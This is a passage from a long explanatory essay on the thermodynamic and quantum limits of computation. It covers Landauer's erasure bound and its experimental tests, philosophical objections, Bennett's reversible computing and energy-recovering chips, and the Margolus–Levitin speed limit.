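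Without friction, no single push can bring the ball to rest on the right from both starting valleys. Frictionless motion can always run backwards, so if such a push existed, its reverse would take a ball at rest on the right to the left valley in one case and the right valley in the other. The laws of motion don't allow two outcomes from the same start and the same push. With friction, a strong, slow push to the right followed by a slow release leaves the ball on the right every time. Friction lets both starting positions lead to the same final state, and it also produces heat.

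The amount of heat follows from counting states. For every microscopic arrangement of the device that counts as a 0, there is a matching one that counts as a 1. If a bit that could be either has W possible arrangements, a bit that is certainly 1 has W/2. The reset therefore lowers the device's entropy by

k ln W − k ln(W/2) = k ln 2

Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, which means that

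Q ≥ kT ln 2

A gas of one molecule gives the same answer more directly. The molecule is somewhere in a box of volume V, and a piston slowly squeezes it into the right half. The molecule exerts an average pressure of kT divided by the volume, and adding up pressure times change in volume from V down to V/2 gives kT ln 2 of work. At constant temperature the molecule's average energy stays the same, so all the work leaves as heat.

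At 300 kelvins the limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. One joule can therefore power at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. Landauer added that his reasoning doesn't guarantee that any device can reach this minimum.

Other operations that lose information must also release heat, and the minimum is proportional to the information lost. Two random inputs to an AND gate hold two bits. The output is 1 only a quarter of the time, so by Shannon's formula it holds 0.81 bits. A gate that keeps only the output therefore loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 0.82 kT of heat. (Landauer's paper gives 1.18 kT for a small machine with exactly this loss, apparently because he forgot to multiply the number of bits by ln 2.) The minimum is lower for data that are not random. If the operator knows that a row of bits is all 0, a procedure designed for that case can in principle turn it into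 all 1 without releasing any heat.

Landauer's principle rests on few premises. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, the physicist Jess Riedel describes it as little more than a rewriting of the definition of temperature. A computer can store some entropy in its own unused parts until they fill up, and then it must push entropy into the environment, which takes an amount of energy that depends on the environment's temperature. Riedel mentions a rare exception, in which a system gives up some other conserved quantity, such as angular momentum, instead of energy.

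### Speed and errors

The minimum applies to a very slow reset. Dragging a particle through a fluid takes a force proportional to its speed, so a faster reset costs more. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, worked out how much more for an operator with complete control over the shape of the valleys at every moment. If the reset takes a time τ, the least average work W lies in the range

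ln 2 + Var(x)/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2Var(x)/(Dτ)

D measures how fast the particle diffuses, and Var(x) is the variance of its starting position, roughly the square of the distance from the hilltop to either valley. The excess over ln 2 grows in proportion to the speed of the reset. The lower figure is for very fast resets, where it is best to push the particle only just past the hilltop and let it settle later. This halves the distance and so quarters the extra work.

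For a microscopic particle in water, with valleys five micrometres apart, Var(x)/D is about 3.7 seconds. A reset in one second would use at least 1.8 kT more energy than the limit, while one lasting 100 seconds could use less than a tenth of kT more. These resets are too slow for a computer, but the extra energy depends on the square of the distance between the valleys. With valleys five nanometres apart and the same D, a one-microsecond reset would need no more extra energy than a one-second reset does at five micrometres.

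Some devices also avoid this kind of friction. *Quantum-enhanced Landauer erasure and storage* (2017) describes an experiment with a crystal of molecular magnets that used a quantum effect to reach the limit while staying fast. But no process with finite time and energy can reach the limit exactly, according to *Finite-Time Processes In Quantum Thermodynamics* (2024). Erasure takes some extra energy even when a bit interacts strongly with its surroundings, because reaching thermal equilibrium takes a minimum time. Physics therefore requires some extra energy for speed, but the amount depends mostly on the device's design.

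Tolerating errors lowers the cost. If the reset succeeds with probability p, the limit becomes

Q ≥ kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

A reset that works only half the time leaves the bit random, so the formula gives a limit of zero. The limit is 0.49 kT at 95% success and 0.64 kT at 99%. With one failure in a million, it is only about 0.002% lower than for a perfect reset, so allowing errors barely lowers the minimum energy for a machine that has to be reliable.

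### Holding a bit and losing it

The height of the hill is separate from the heat of erasure. Thermal motion occasionally throws the ball over the hill, at a rate that falls as e^(−E/kT) for a hill of height E. If the ball gets 10^12 chances a second, the hill must be about 47 kT high to keep it in place for about ten years, which is 68 times the Landauer limit.

A machine doesn't have to lose that energy. It can lower the hill slowly, tilt the valleys and raise the hill again, getting back nearly all the energy it puts in. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*, a review, cites an operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT that lost only 0.01 kT. The operation was logically reversible, meaning it discarded no information.

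Landauer also analysed a cruder device that does turn the energy of a bit into heat. The hill stays up, the machine tilts the valleys by an energy 2Δ, and thermal motion eventually carries the ball across. The ball then loses the whole 2Δ. The tilt has to be large because the device can switch only cosh(Δ/kT) times before its stored data decay. To switch 10^15 times, it must lose about 70 kT each time. He warned that this relation between speed and loss has "no really general significance", since it comes from one special model. Ordinary chips waste energy in a similar way, by draining away a bit's charge when the bit changes.

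### Testing the limit

For about fifty years nobody tested the principle, because 10^-21 joules is too little heat to measure directly. Experimenters eventually found a way to infer it from the motion of a small particle. If they know the forces on the particle and film its path, they can calculate the work done on it. This calculation excludes the power used by the camera, laser and computer.

Antoine Bérut and colleagues in Lyon published the first test of Landauer's principle in 2012. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a fuller account. The team's bit was a glass bead two micrometres across, in water. A laser beam jumped 10,000 times a second between two points about a micrometre apart, which created two energy wells with a barrier between them. At full laser power the barrier was over 8 kT high, and the bead would have crossed it about once in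 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the team dimmed the laser over one second until the barrier was 2.2 kT high, moved the water-filled cell so that the water dragged the bead towards one side, and turned the laser up again.

The average heat fell as the pushing stage grew longer, exceeding the limit by about 8 kT divided by the length of that stage in seconds. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow push gave 0.72 kT, compared with a predicted 0.693 kT. The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks because the team averaged only over the runs in which the bead ended in the right place, which were at most 95% of the total. They also measured only the heat from the drag, and relied on simulations to show that the rest came to about a tenth of the limit.

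*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) removed most of these doubts. The experiment used a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across and replaced the physical valleys with computed forces. Every 10 milliseconds, a computer located the particle in a camera image, calculated the force that a double valley of the chosen shape would exert on it, and applied that force with electrodes. This allowed a hill of 13 kT, high enough to make erasure complete. For very slow cycles, the work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

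They also ran a control, which is the best evidence in any of these experiments that erasure takes work because it reduces two possible states to one. The computer lowered and raised the hill exactly as before but never tilted the valleys, so the particle ended up on either side at random and the number of possible states stayed at two. The work for slow cycles was then only 0.05 kT, again with an uncertainty of 0.03.

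In both experiments, some runs released less heat than the limit, and a few drew heat from the water, because thermal motion sometimes happened to carry the particle the right way. The limit applies to the average over many runs, and nobody can arrange for thermal motion to help every time.

In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2014) used magnets, which are closer to computer memory than beads in water. Each magnet was less than 100 nanometres wide and pointed up or down along its longer axis. One magnetic field removed the energy barrier between the two directions, and another tilted the magnets towards the chosen one. The team used a laser beam covering about 10,000 magnets to measure how far their magnetisation lagged behind the fields, and calculated the energy lost from this lag. Erasure used 6.09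 ± 1.43 zeptojoules per magnet (a zeptojoule is 10^-21 joules), about twice the limit of 2.87. A second set of runs gave 4.2 ± 0.9. The team attributed the excess mainly to magnets lying about a degree out of line. The results are good evidence that a practical kind of bit can get close to the limit, but a weaker test of its exact value. The measurements also exclude the energy needed to generate the fields, which any real device would have to supply as well.

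Physicists testing the principle in quantum systems have had to change the question somewhat. *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) used one trapped ion and found that the principle holds once the equation includes terms for quantum information. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (2024), Aimet, Tajik and colleagues used two parallel clouds of ultracold rubidium, 49 micrometres long. They cut the link between the clouds in about two milliseconds, then tracked the clouds for up to 65 milliseconds more by releasing the atoms and photographing the interference pattern. From many repetitions they reconstructed the quantum state, then treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its environment.

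The quantities they calculated fitted a generalised form of the principle, in which the system's change in entropy and the energy passed to the environment must balance changes in correlation and in the environment's state. But there was no bit to erase, and the energy term was very small, so the experiment is better evidence for the underlying quantum theory than for the energy needed to erase a bit.

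The newest result comes from Jerusalem, and press coverage in October 2026 put its energy use at five times the limit. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) store the bit in the position of a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor. The vortex sat in a niobium film 55 nanometres thick, at 4.2 kelvins, and could rest at either of two spots a few nanometres apart. An oscillating current pushed it back and forth while a magnetic sensor on a fine tip tracked it to within a nanometre. The work per cycle can be calculated from how far the vortex lags behind the push.

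In the best case, a full cycle used four times as much energy as the limit. A cycle moves the vortex across the hill twice, while resetting a random bit moves it across only half the time on average, so a cycle should use four times as much energy as an erasure. By that reckoning the vortex had reached the limit, but only when driven so slowly that it kept hopping by itself and could not have stored anything. The figure of five times the limit comes from a simulation fitted to the measurements, and is for an erasure at 150 kilohertz, fast enough for the vortex to work as a memory. Fridman and colleagues say that their method could not carry out a true erasure. They expect energy use of about ten times the limit at speeds up to 250 megahertz.

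### Why a refrigerator doesn't help

At 4.2 kelvins the Landauer limit is 4.0 × 10^-23 joules. Five times that is 2.0 × 10^-22 joules, about a fourteenth of the limit at room temperature, so it seems that a cooled chip could erase a bit using less energy than the room-temperature limit.

The heat still has to go somewhere, and on Earth that means a room at about 300 kelvins. Moving it there takes a refrigerator, which is a heat engine running backwards, so Carnot's limit applies. A refrigerator that removes heat Q at temperature Tcold and releases it at Thot needs at least this much work:

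work ≥ Q (Thot/Tcold − 1)

The room receives the original heat plus the work, a total of at least Q × Thot/Tcold. For one erasure at the cold limit, Q is kTcold ln 2, and the total is

kTcold ln 2 × Thot/Tcold = kThot ln 2

Cooling a computer doesn't lower the minimum energy for erasing a bit once refrigeration is included. Moving heat from 4.2 kelvins to a room at 300 kelvins turns each joule into at least 71, which raises the limit from 4.0 × 10^-23 joules to 2.87 × 10^-21, the same as for a bit erased at room temperature. The vortex bit, which uses five times the limit at 4.2 kelvins, therefore still uses five times the limit if the refrigerator is perfect. A refrigerator that needed four times the ideal work would raise this to about 20 times the limit.

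Cooling may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as the lack of resistance in superconducting wires. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, notes that refrigeration considerably shrinks the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Reducing it by a factor of 71, or even several hundred, would still leave much of it. But refrigeration cannot lower the limit itself, which depends on the temperature of the place where the heat ends up. A machine that could radiate its heat into deep space, at 2.7 kelvins, would have a limit about 110 times lower than one on Earth.

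### Circular, or just derived?

Some philosophers and physicists have never accepted Landauer's principle, and much of the dispute concerns Maxwell's demon. The demon is an imaginary creature that watches the molecules of a gas and opens a small door to let fast ones through one way and slow ones the other. The sorting apparently takes no energy, yet it creates a temperature difference that could drive an engine. Charles Bennett, and independently Oliver Penrose, answered that the demon has to remember what it sees and must eventually erase its memory, and that the energy needed for erasure cancels the gain.

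In *Exorcist XIV*, a two-part paper of 1998 and 1999, the philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected that this argument is circular. If the demon obeys the second law, it fails for that reason alone, and Landauer's principle adds nothing. If it doesn't, a principle derived from the second law can't be assumed to hold. Bennett later conceded that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but maintained that it is useful.

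This seems right as a criticism of attempts to prove the second law, but it doesn't weaken the limit on computers. An engineer who wants to know how little energy a machine can use can assume the second law, just as Carnot assumed that perpetual motion is impossible.

Norton's other objection does apply to computers. He argued that a memory full of data differs from a gas because each bit is definitely 0 or 1, even if nobody knows which, so he saw no reason why it should have an extra k ln 2 of entropy to lose. Landauer had already argued that, averaged over many resets, resetting random data takes as much energy as resetting bits in thermal equilibrium, but Norton thought it illegitimate to treat the two alike.

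James Ladyman and several colleagues responded with a proof that avoids the step. Suppose that resetting a bit could take less than kT ln 2 of work. A box holds one molecule, a partition divides the box, and a memory bit records which side the molecule is on. The molecule pushes the partition outwards, which extracts kT ln 2 of work from the surrounding heat. Resetting the memory bit then takes less work than was extracted, so the full cycle returns everything to its starting state while turning heat into work, which the second law forbids on average. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports that Koski and colleagues extracted nearly kT ln 2 of work per bit in a real experiment of this type, using a single-electron device at about 0.1 kelvin.

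Norton replied in 2011 that the steps allowed in this proof could be combined to erase a bit without dissipating energy, which would make the proof inconsistent. Ladyman and Katie Robertson defended the proof in 2013, arguing that no such combination works and that Norton had not shown that any of the steps violate the second law. Ladyman and Robertson seem to have the stronger argument. Jun and colleagues provide some independent support, since their particle was always definitely on one side or the other and the erasure still took kT ln 2.

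### Fluctuations

Norton's later argument would raise the minimum energy needed for computing. All these proofs rely on processes that create no entropy because every force is almost exactly in balance. That idealisation is harmless for a large piston, but at the scale of single molecules, thermal motion would push an almost balanced process backwards as readily as forwards, so it would never reliably finish. Norton calculates that a process must create entropy of at least k ln r to make the finished state r times as likely as the starting state. Odds of 19 to 1 require 2.9k, about four times Landauer's k ln 2, and odds of a million to one require 13.8k. On this view, every step that a computer reliably completes at this scale, not just erasure, creates more entropy than Landauer's minimum.

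The experiments don't settle this, even though the control run of Jun and colleagues used almost no energy. The experimenters deliberately left out the energy used by the apparatus that drove the particle through its cycle, and Norton is right that a complete account has to include it. But the k ln r applies to the whole driven process, however many bits take part. If a single mechanism drives a billion bits through a step together, each bit's share is negligible. Norton's argument therefore looks like a serious problem for a machine that drives each bit separately, but a minor one for a large machine with a shared clock. In either case, the energy used to drive the process can only add to Landauer's minimum.

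### The gate that ran below kT

In 2016, Miquel López-Suárez, Igor Neri and Luca Gammaitoni challenged the limit directly, reporting an experiment in which an irreversible logic gate lost well below kT ln 2 of energy when run slowly enough. The gate computed OR, whose output is 1 if either input is 1. Two electrodes carried the inputs as voltages, and a tiny flexible beam bent towards them if either was on. The operation is logically irreversible because more than one combination of inputs gives an output of 1. The team concluded that logical irreversibility requires no minimum energy loss.

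The measurement can be correct without contradicting the limit. After the beam bends, anyone can still read the inputs from the voltages on the electrodes. Different inputs still leave the device in different states, so no information has been lost. Landauer had already described a gate that computes AND while keeping its inputs, and classed it as reversible. He also wrote that states need not merge during the logical step itself, but that the merging "must eventually take place".

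Two of the same researchers tested a true reset that year, again with a micromechanical device, and measured heat close to the limit that theory predicts (Neri and López-Suárez, 2016, *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*). The OR gate had given off little heat because it hadn't erased anything yet. The machine would give off more when it cleared the inputs to make room for new ones.

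## Computing without erasing information

The Landauer limit applies to erasing a bit, but an older, stronger claim covered every step of a computation. In a 1949 lecture at the University of Illinois, John von Neumann estimated the least energy that a machine must lose "per elementary act of information", such as deciding between two alternatives or sending one bit. His formula was kT ln N for a choice among N alternatives, which equals the Landauer limit when N is 2.

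Von Neumann compared this minimum with the energy used by real devices. By his figures, a neuron used about 3 × 10^-10 joules each time it fired, and a vacuum tube about 6 × 10^-5 joules each time it switched. Even the neuron used 10^11 times the minimum, and he concluded that thermodynamics was "missing a large part of the story". Most of this survives only in Arthur Burks's summary in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Burks edited from von Neumann's lectures after von Neumann's death.

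Two physicists at IBM showed that von Neumann was wrong. His claim would have limited any machine to 3.5 × 10^20 steps of any kind per joule. They narrowed the claim twelve years after he made it and disproved it after another twelve.

### How the limit on each step failed

Landauer (1994), in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, recalled that the claim had seemed to follow from what everyone believed in the 1950s. People thought that sending a bit down a wire took kT ln 2 of energy and that measuring something took a similar amount, and computers do a great deal of both. Neither belief was true in general. People argued, for example, that seeing a molecule takes a photon energetic enough to stand out from the thermal glow, and they assumed that this energy is lost. Landauer found it puzzling that they had accepted one wasteful method of measuring as the best possible.

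Landauer concluded in his 1961 paper that only steps that discard information must lose energy, but he still thought that any useful computer must discard a lot of information. In a reversible machine, every possible state has to lead to a different next state, so each bit must come out as 1 in exactly half of all cases. That rules out AND, which gives 1 in only a quarter of cases. Among operations on one or two bits, it leaves only copying a bit's value forward, NOT, XOR (which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1) and the opposite of XOR, and no combination of those can produce AND.

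Larger gates can avoid this by keeping their inputs. Landauer described one, but objected that a long program would fill the machine with leftover data. The program would also need a fresh blank bit for every AND, and blanking those bits before it starts is itself erasure.

Charles Bennett found the answer and published it in 1973. When he first explained it to Landauer in 1971, Landauer neither believed nor understood it, and took some months to accept it. In *Information Is Physical* (1991), Landauer wrote that computers have no unavoidable energy consumption per step.

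Von Neumann's estimate failed in much the same way as the limits on telephone lines and microscopes. Its weak premise was that a machine must lose the energy in its signals, which physicists could have challenged with the physics known in 1949. Even so, Landauer published the gate that avoids the limit without seeing what it made possible.

### A gate that keeps its inputs

That gate is now named after Tommaso Toffoli, who studied it in the late 1970s. It has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits, a and b, pass through unchanged, and the third bit, c, flips if a and b are both 1.

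| Input a b c | Output a b c |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 |

Every pattern appears exactly once in the right-hand column, so the output determines the input. The gate is also its own inverse, because applying it twice flips c twice or not at all.

If c starts as 0, it ends as a AND b. If c starts as 1, it ends as the opposite, a NAND b. NAND gates alone can build any logical function. If a is 1 and c starts as 0, c ends as a copy of b. The gate can therefore do everything that ordinary gates do, as long as there is a supply of bits with known values and somewhere to store the leftover bits.

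### Compute, copy, run backwards

In *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, Bennett began with a machine that records each step on a spare blank tape, so that it can always retrace its steps. This alone only postpones the problem, because the tape must be blank again before the next job, and erasing random data releases heat.

But the record isn't random. The program and its input determine every entry, so the machine can clear the record by running the whole program in reverse. Unfortunately this also turns the answer back into the input. Bennett's solution was to copy the answer first:

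1. Run the program forwards, recording every step.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the program backwards, which clears the record and the original of the answer.

The copying is reversible because the memory was blank beforehand. At the end the machine holds the input and the answer, and everything else is blank.

Toffoli gates can do this on a small scale. Suppose we want to know whether four bits a, b, c and d are all 1. Two scratch bits, s and t, and an answer bit, r, start at 0. One gate puts a AND b into s, a second puts c AND d into t, and a third puts s AND t into r. Repeating the second gate returns t to 0, and repeating the first returns s to 0. This takes five gates instead of the usual three, but erases nothing. An ordinary circuit that kept only the answer would lose 3.66 bits if its inputs were random, and so release at least 2.5 kT of heat.

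### The price in time and memory

Running the computation backwards roughly doubles the number of steps. Memory is a bigger problem, because the record grows with every step. A program that takes 10^12 steps and normally needs a million units of memory would need a million times as much memory.

Bennett's 1973 paper already contained a partial remedy, which is to split a program of T steps and memory S into n segments and clear the record after each one, keeping only a snapshot of the memory at that point. The record then needs T/n units and the snapshots need nS. The total is smallest, at 2√(TS), when n = √(T/S). In the example, a thousand segments reduce the extra memory from 10^12 units to 2 × 10^9. The snapshots need clearing too, so the machine performs each original step four times, twice forward and twice backward.

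In 1989 Bennett applied the same trick repeatedly. To advance two segments without keeping the snapshot between them, the machine runs the first segment, runs the second, and then runs the first backwards, for a total of three runs. The machine can then treat the pair as one longer segment and repeat the process, so 2^n segments take 3^n runs but only n + 1 snapshots at a time. About a million segments (n = 20) need 21 snapshots and 3,300 times as many runs as segments. Grouping the segments in tens is much faster. Ten segments take 19 runs, so a million segments need 55 snapshots but only 47 times as many runs.

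Other methods trade time against memory differently. Buhrman, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation*, describe one that uses hardly any extra memory but takes exponentially long, and show how to construct methods between that and Bennett's. Nobody knows whether any method can make every program reversible while multiplying both time and memory by at most a fixed factor. *Separations of reversible and irreversible space-time complexity classes* conjectures that none can.

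These overheads come from mechanically converting an arbitrary program to reversible form. Bennett noted in *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (1982) that many calculations, such as solving differential equations numerically, have reversible methods that take no extra time or memory.

### Why real machines still lose energy

A reversible machine needs something to push it forwards. Bennett's favourite example was RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes from DNA into RNA. It adds one chemical letter at a time and can run backwards, removing the letters it has added. If its raw materials are 10% more concentrated than at equilibrium, it takes 11 steps forwards for every 10 back, and each step of net progress uses kT ln(11/10), or about 0.1 kT. For small losses, the net speed is proportional to the energy used per step. The energy per step can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero, but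 the machine then hardly moves. In bacteria the enzyme adds about 30 letters a second and uses roughly 20 kT on each.

Electronic circuits behave similarly. A conventional chip charges a wire of capacitance C by connecting it suddenly to a voltage V, which wastes ½CV² in the resistance R of the circuit. If the voltage instead rises steadily over a time t, the current is CV/t and the heat is

(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

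When t is 100 times RC, the loss is one fiftieth of the conventional loss. Lowering the voltage equally slowly can then return the energy stored on the wire to the power supply. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. Doubling the time halves the loss per operation, but the machine then needs twice as many circuits to do the same work in the same time, and the net benefit depends on the machine's size and cooling.

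Edward Fredkin and Toffoli designed an imaginary computer that avoids this trade-off. Billiard balls represent the 1s, and fixed mirrors steer them into collisions that act as logic gates. With perfect balls and no friction, it would run at full speed and lose no energy. But each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's path. Bennett calculated that an initial error of one part in 10^15 would make the paths unpredictable after a few dozen collisions. Even with perfect aim, the changing gravitational pull of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would ruin the computation within a few hundred collisions.

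The balls' paths therefore need correcting, and correction is irreversible because it turns many slightly wrong states into the same right one. The least heat it can release depends on how much information the errors contain. If one bit in a million goes wrong at random, each error contains about 21 bits of information, and removing that information releases at least 0.000015 kT of heat per bit processed, nearly 50,000 times less than the Landauer limit. A machine that corrects its errors must therefore release some heat, but if its parts are reliable it can release far less than kT ln 2 per step.

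Running more slowly increases errors, however. Bennett's copying machines can make an error on every attempted step, forwards or backwards, and a weakly driven machine makes many attempts for each step of progress. A copier with an inherent error rate of one in 10,000 would make about one error in 1,000 if driven at 0.1 kT per step. At 0.0001 kT, its copies would be almost worthless. Better parts can lower the inherent rate, so this isn't a physical limit either, but any given machine has a speed below which it makes too many errors to be useful.

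Norton's argument that a machine must use energy to finish reliably also applies here, but the amount can be small. By Bennett's formula, a machine driven at 0.1 kT per step needs about 3.4 kT extra, once per program, to be in its final state 95% of the time.

### Chips that recover energy

For years the only designs for reversible computers used mechanical devices or chains of chemical reactions, and Landauer wondered whether some deep reason ruled out electrical ones. No such reason existed, and in 1982 Konstantin Likharev proposed an electrical version using Josephson junctions, in which a thin barrier separates two superconductors. It needed very closely matched components, and by 1994 Landauer thought the technology would soon stop being a serious candidate. Superconducting logic must also be kept cold, and refrigeration takes energy, so a reversible gate at 4.2 kelvins must lose less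 than about a hundredth of the room-temperature value of kT ln 2 to offer an advantage.

Ordinary silicon turned out to be usable too. At a workshop in 1992, several engineers presented adiabatic versions of CMOS, the standard kind of chip circuit. AND and OR gates work in these circuits if their inputs stay in place until the circuit has run backwards and recovered the energy. Landauer admitted that he had missed the possibility of adiabatic CMOS because he thought such gates had no place in a reversible machine.

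The best-known recent attempt is Ice River, a test chip from the London startup Vaire Computing. Its on-chip power supply is a resonator that passes energy to the logic and takes part of it back. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* compares it to a pendulum. According to TechRadar, the chip used about 30% less energy than a standard processor in tests in August 2025. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers, at 500 megahertz. If the factor is the energy a conventional circuit would use divided by the energy the chip uses, these are savings of 44% and 29%, and the second fits TechRadar's figure.

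Those savings are smaller than the 50% that Vaire said its technology could achieve, as Kahn (2025) reported before the August tests. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the team had worked mostly on the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised, and that a second chip would concentrate on the logic. A saving of 30% is real progress for a first chip, but it equals only about a year of ordinary hardware improvement at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate. It would also still leave most of the 24 million kT that a current chip uses for each FLOP. Condon, Doty and colleagues (October 2026) judged in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* that reversible hardware was not yet ready for widespread use.

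### Does clearing the input cancel the saving?

The physicist David Wolpert has a more basic objection. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he said that reusing a reversible computer requires erasing the old input and everything the computer stored along the way, which in his view cancels any energy savings. Landauer similarly argued in 1961 that a reversible machine only moves its erasures elsewhere.

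Bennett's method answers the part of the objection about stored intermediate results, because the backward run clears them without erasing anything. The input is harder to clear, because most computations can't be undone from the answer alone (knowing that two numbers add up to 10 doesn't reveal which numbers they were). The machine therefore has to keep the input, which takes up space that will eventually be needed for something else. Condon and colleagues, including Wolpert, make the narrower objection that a machine that runs repeatedly and overwrites its old inputs must use energy to erase them.

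Wolpert's objection is correct, but the machine has to erase only one bit per bit of input, rather than one per step. Take a program that reads a million bits and runs for 10^15 steps. If a conventional machine erases one bit at each step, it must release at least 2.9 × 10^-6 joules. A reversible machine that erases its input at the end must release at least 2.9 × 10^-15 joules, a billion times less. Erasing an answer of similar length would only double that. The saving disappears for very short computations on a lot of fresh data, where there are about as many input bits as steps.

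A machine can sometimes clear even its input without losing information. If another copy exists, the machine can clear its own by comparing the two, which is copying in reverse. If the answer determines the input, as when a program encrypts a message with a key that it keeps, Bennett showed how to remove the input by computing it again from the answer. This second method is practical only if that computation is reasonably quick.

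Wolpert has a stronger case when he says that people confuse logical with thermodynamic reversibility. A slow piston can erase a random bit by squeezing a one-molecule gas into half its box. Letting the gas expand again returns the work and makes the bit random again, because the erasure only moved entropy from the bit to the surroundings. Bennett pointed out that applying the same procedure to a bit with a known value irreversibly increases total entropy by k ln 2.

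Intermediate results are bits of this kind, since the input determines them. A machine that erases them one by one as if they were random creates entropy unnecessarily, whereas a new input brings in entropy that must eventually leave. Consistent with this, Wolpert's *Extending Landauer's Bound from Bit Erasure to Arbitrary Computation* (2015) finds that the minimum work for a reusable computer depends only on which outputs go with which inputs, not on the number of steps in between.

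Reversible gates may not be the only way to approach that minimum. Condon and colleagues studied circuits whose gates erase their inputs, and counted only the entropy created beyond Landauer's minimum. Here too, a slower circuit can waste less. To check whether n random bits are all 1, a fast tree of gates creates extra entropy proportional to n, while a single chain of gates that takes the bits one after another creates no more than a fixed amount, however large n is.

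### What remains of the Landauer limit

The Landauer limit is still a physical limit on erasing a bit of random data. For computing in general it is a design-bound limit, because it applies only to machines that discard information as they compute. It therefore does not limit how many operations a joule can power. A reversible machine still loses energy when it discards new data, when it corrects errors and when it runs at speed. The first two losses can be very small. The loss from speed depends on the device, and the work of Landauer and Bennett does not establish a minimum above zero for it.

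Beating the limit in practice is much harder than this suggests. If converting a program multiplies its steps by 47, as in the example with a million segments, the reversible machine must lose less than 0.015 kT per step to do better than an ideal machine that erases one bit at each original step. It must also run slowly enough to keep its losses that low, and work reliably at that speed. *Thermodynamics of stochastic Turing machines* (2015) asks whether reversible computers are desirable, given that living cells work efficiently without strict reversibility. Cells could in principle take RNA apart reversibly by checking each letter against the original gene. Instead they break it down without checking, and Bennett suggested that the gains in speed and flexibility outweigh the extra kT ln 4 dissipated per letter.

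Today's chips use so much more energy per operation than the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 that, for now, reversible circuits are mainly useful for recovering the energy of ordinary signals. The limit will matter only after efficiency improves by several more orders of magnitude. Until someone builds a reversible machine that works below it, engineers can reasonably use kT ln 2 per operation as a planning figure for conventional computers, but it doesn't show that physics forbids anything better.

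## Quantum and gravitational ceilings on speed and memory

A reversible computer can in principle lose almost no energy as heat, but it still has to contain energy. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system can change and how much information it can hold, and both limits depend on the energy the system contains. Running a computer reversibly therefore doesn't avoid them.

Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, proposed an early quantum limit on computing speed in 1962. He took the uncertainty principle to mean that a signal of energy E needs at least about h/E seconds, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. If all of a machine's mass served as signal energy, E would be mc², and the machine could process at most mc²/h bits per second, or about 1.4 × 10^50 per kilogram.

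Bremermann's number has held up better than his argument for it. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm showed in the 1960s that a precise energy measurement doesn't have to take a long time. However, a system does need time to become distinguishable from its earlier state.

### How fast a state can change

Two quantum states are perfectly distinguishable only if their overlap, a number between 0 and 1, is zero. A bit that flips from 0 to 1 has to move between two such states. In 1945 Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm found a minimum time for this, πħ/2ΔE, where ħ is h/2π and ΔE is the spread in the system's energy. This still seemed to allow very fast changes at low energy, because a system can have a small average energy and a huge spread. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998),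 ruled that out by proving a similar limit for the average energy E, measured from the lowest energy the system can have:

t ≥ πħ/2E = h/4E

One joule therefore allows at most 4/h, or 6 × 10^33, changes per second.

The short proof can be pictured with clock hands, one for each energy the system might have, each turning at a speed proportional to its energy. The overlap between the system's present state and its starting state is the length of the average of all the hands, weighted by the probability of each energy. At the start, the hands all point the same way and the overlap is 1. The system reaches a state fully distinguishable from the starting one when the hands cancel out and the overlap is 0, which takes a while if most of them turn slowly.

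In symbols, the average of the hands after a time t is S = Σ p e^(−iεt/ħ), summed over energies ε with probabilities p. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting x = εt/ħ and averaging gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When the hands cancel, the real and imaginary parts of S are both zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

A system that is equally likely to have energy 0 or 2E changes state in the minimum time, h/4E. In that time, the phase of the higher-energy part makes half a turn relative to the other part, which makes the new state fully distinguishable from the first. After another half turn the system is back where it started, so it can only flip back and forth between two states. Margolus and Levitin found that a system can run through a long sequence of new states at only half this rate, about 3 × 10^33 per second per joule. According to Lloyd, small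 quantum computers made of trapped ions or nuclear spins already flip their bits in the minimum time, if E counts only the energy of the interaction that flips them.

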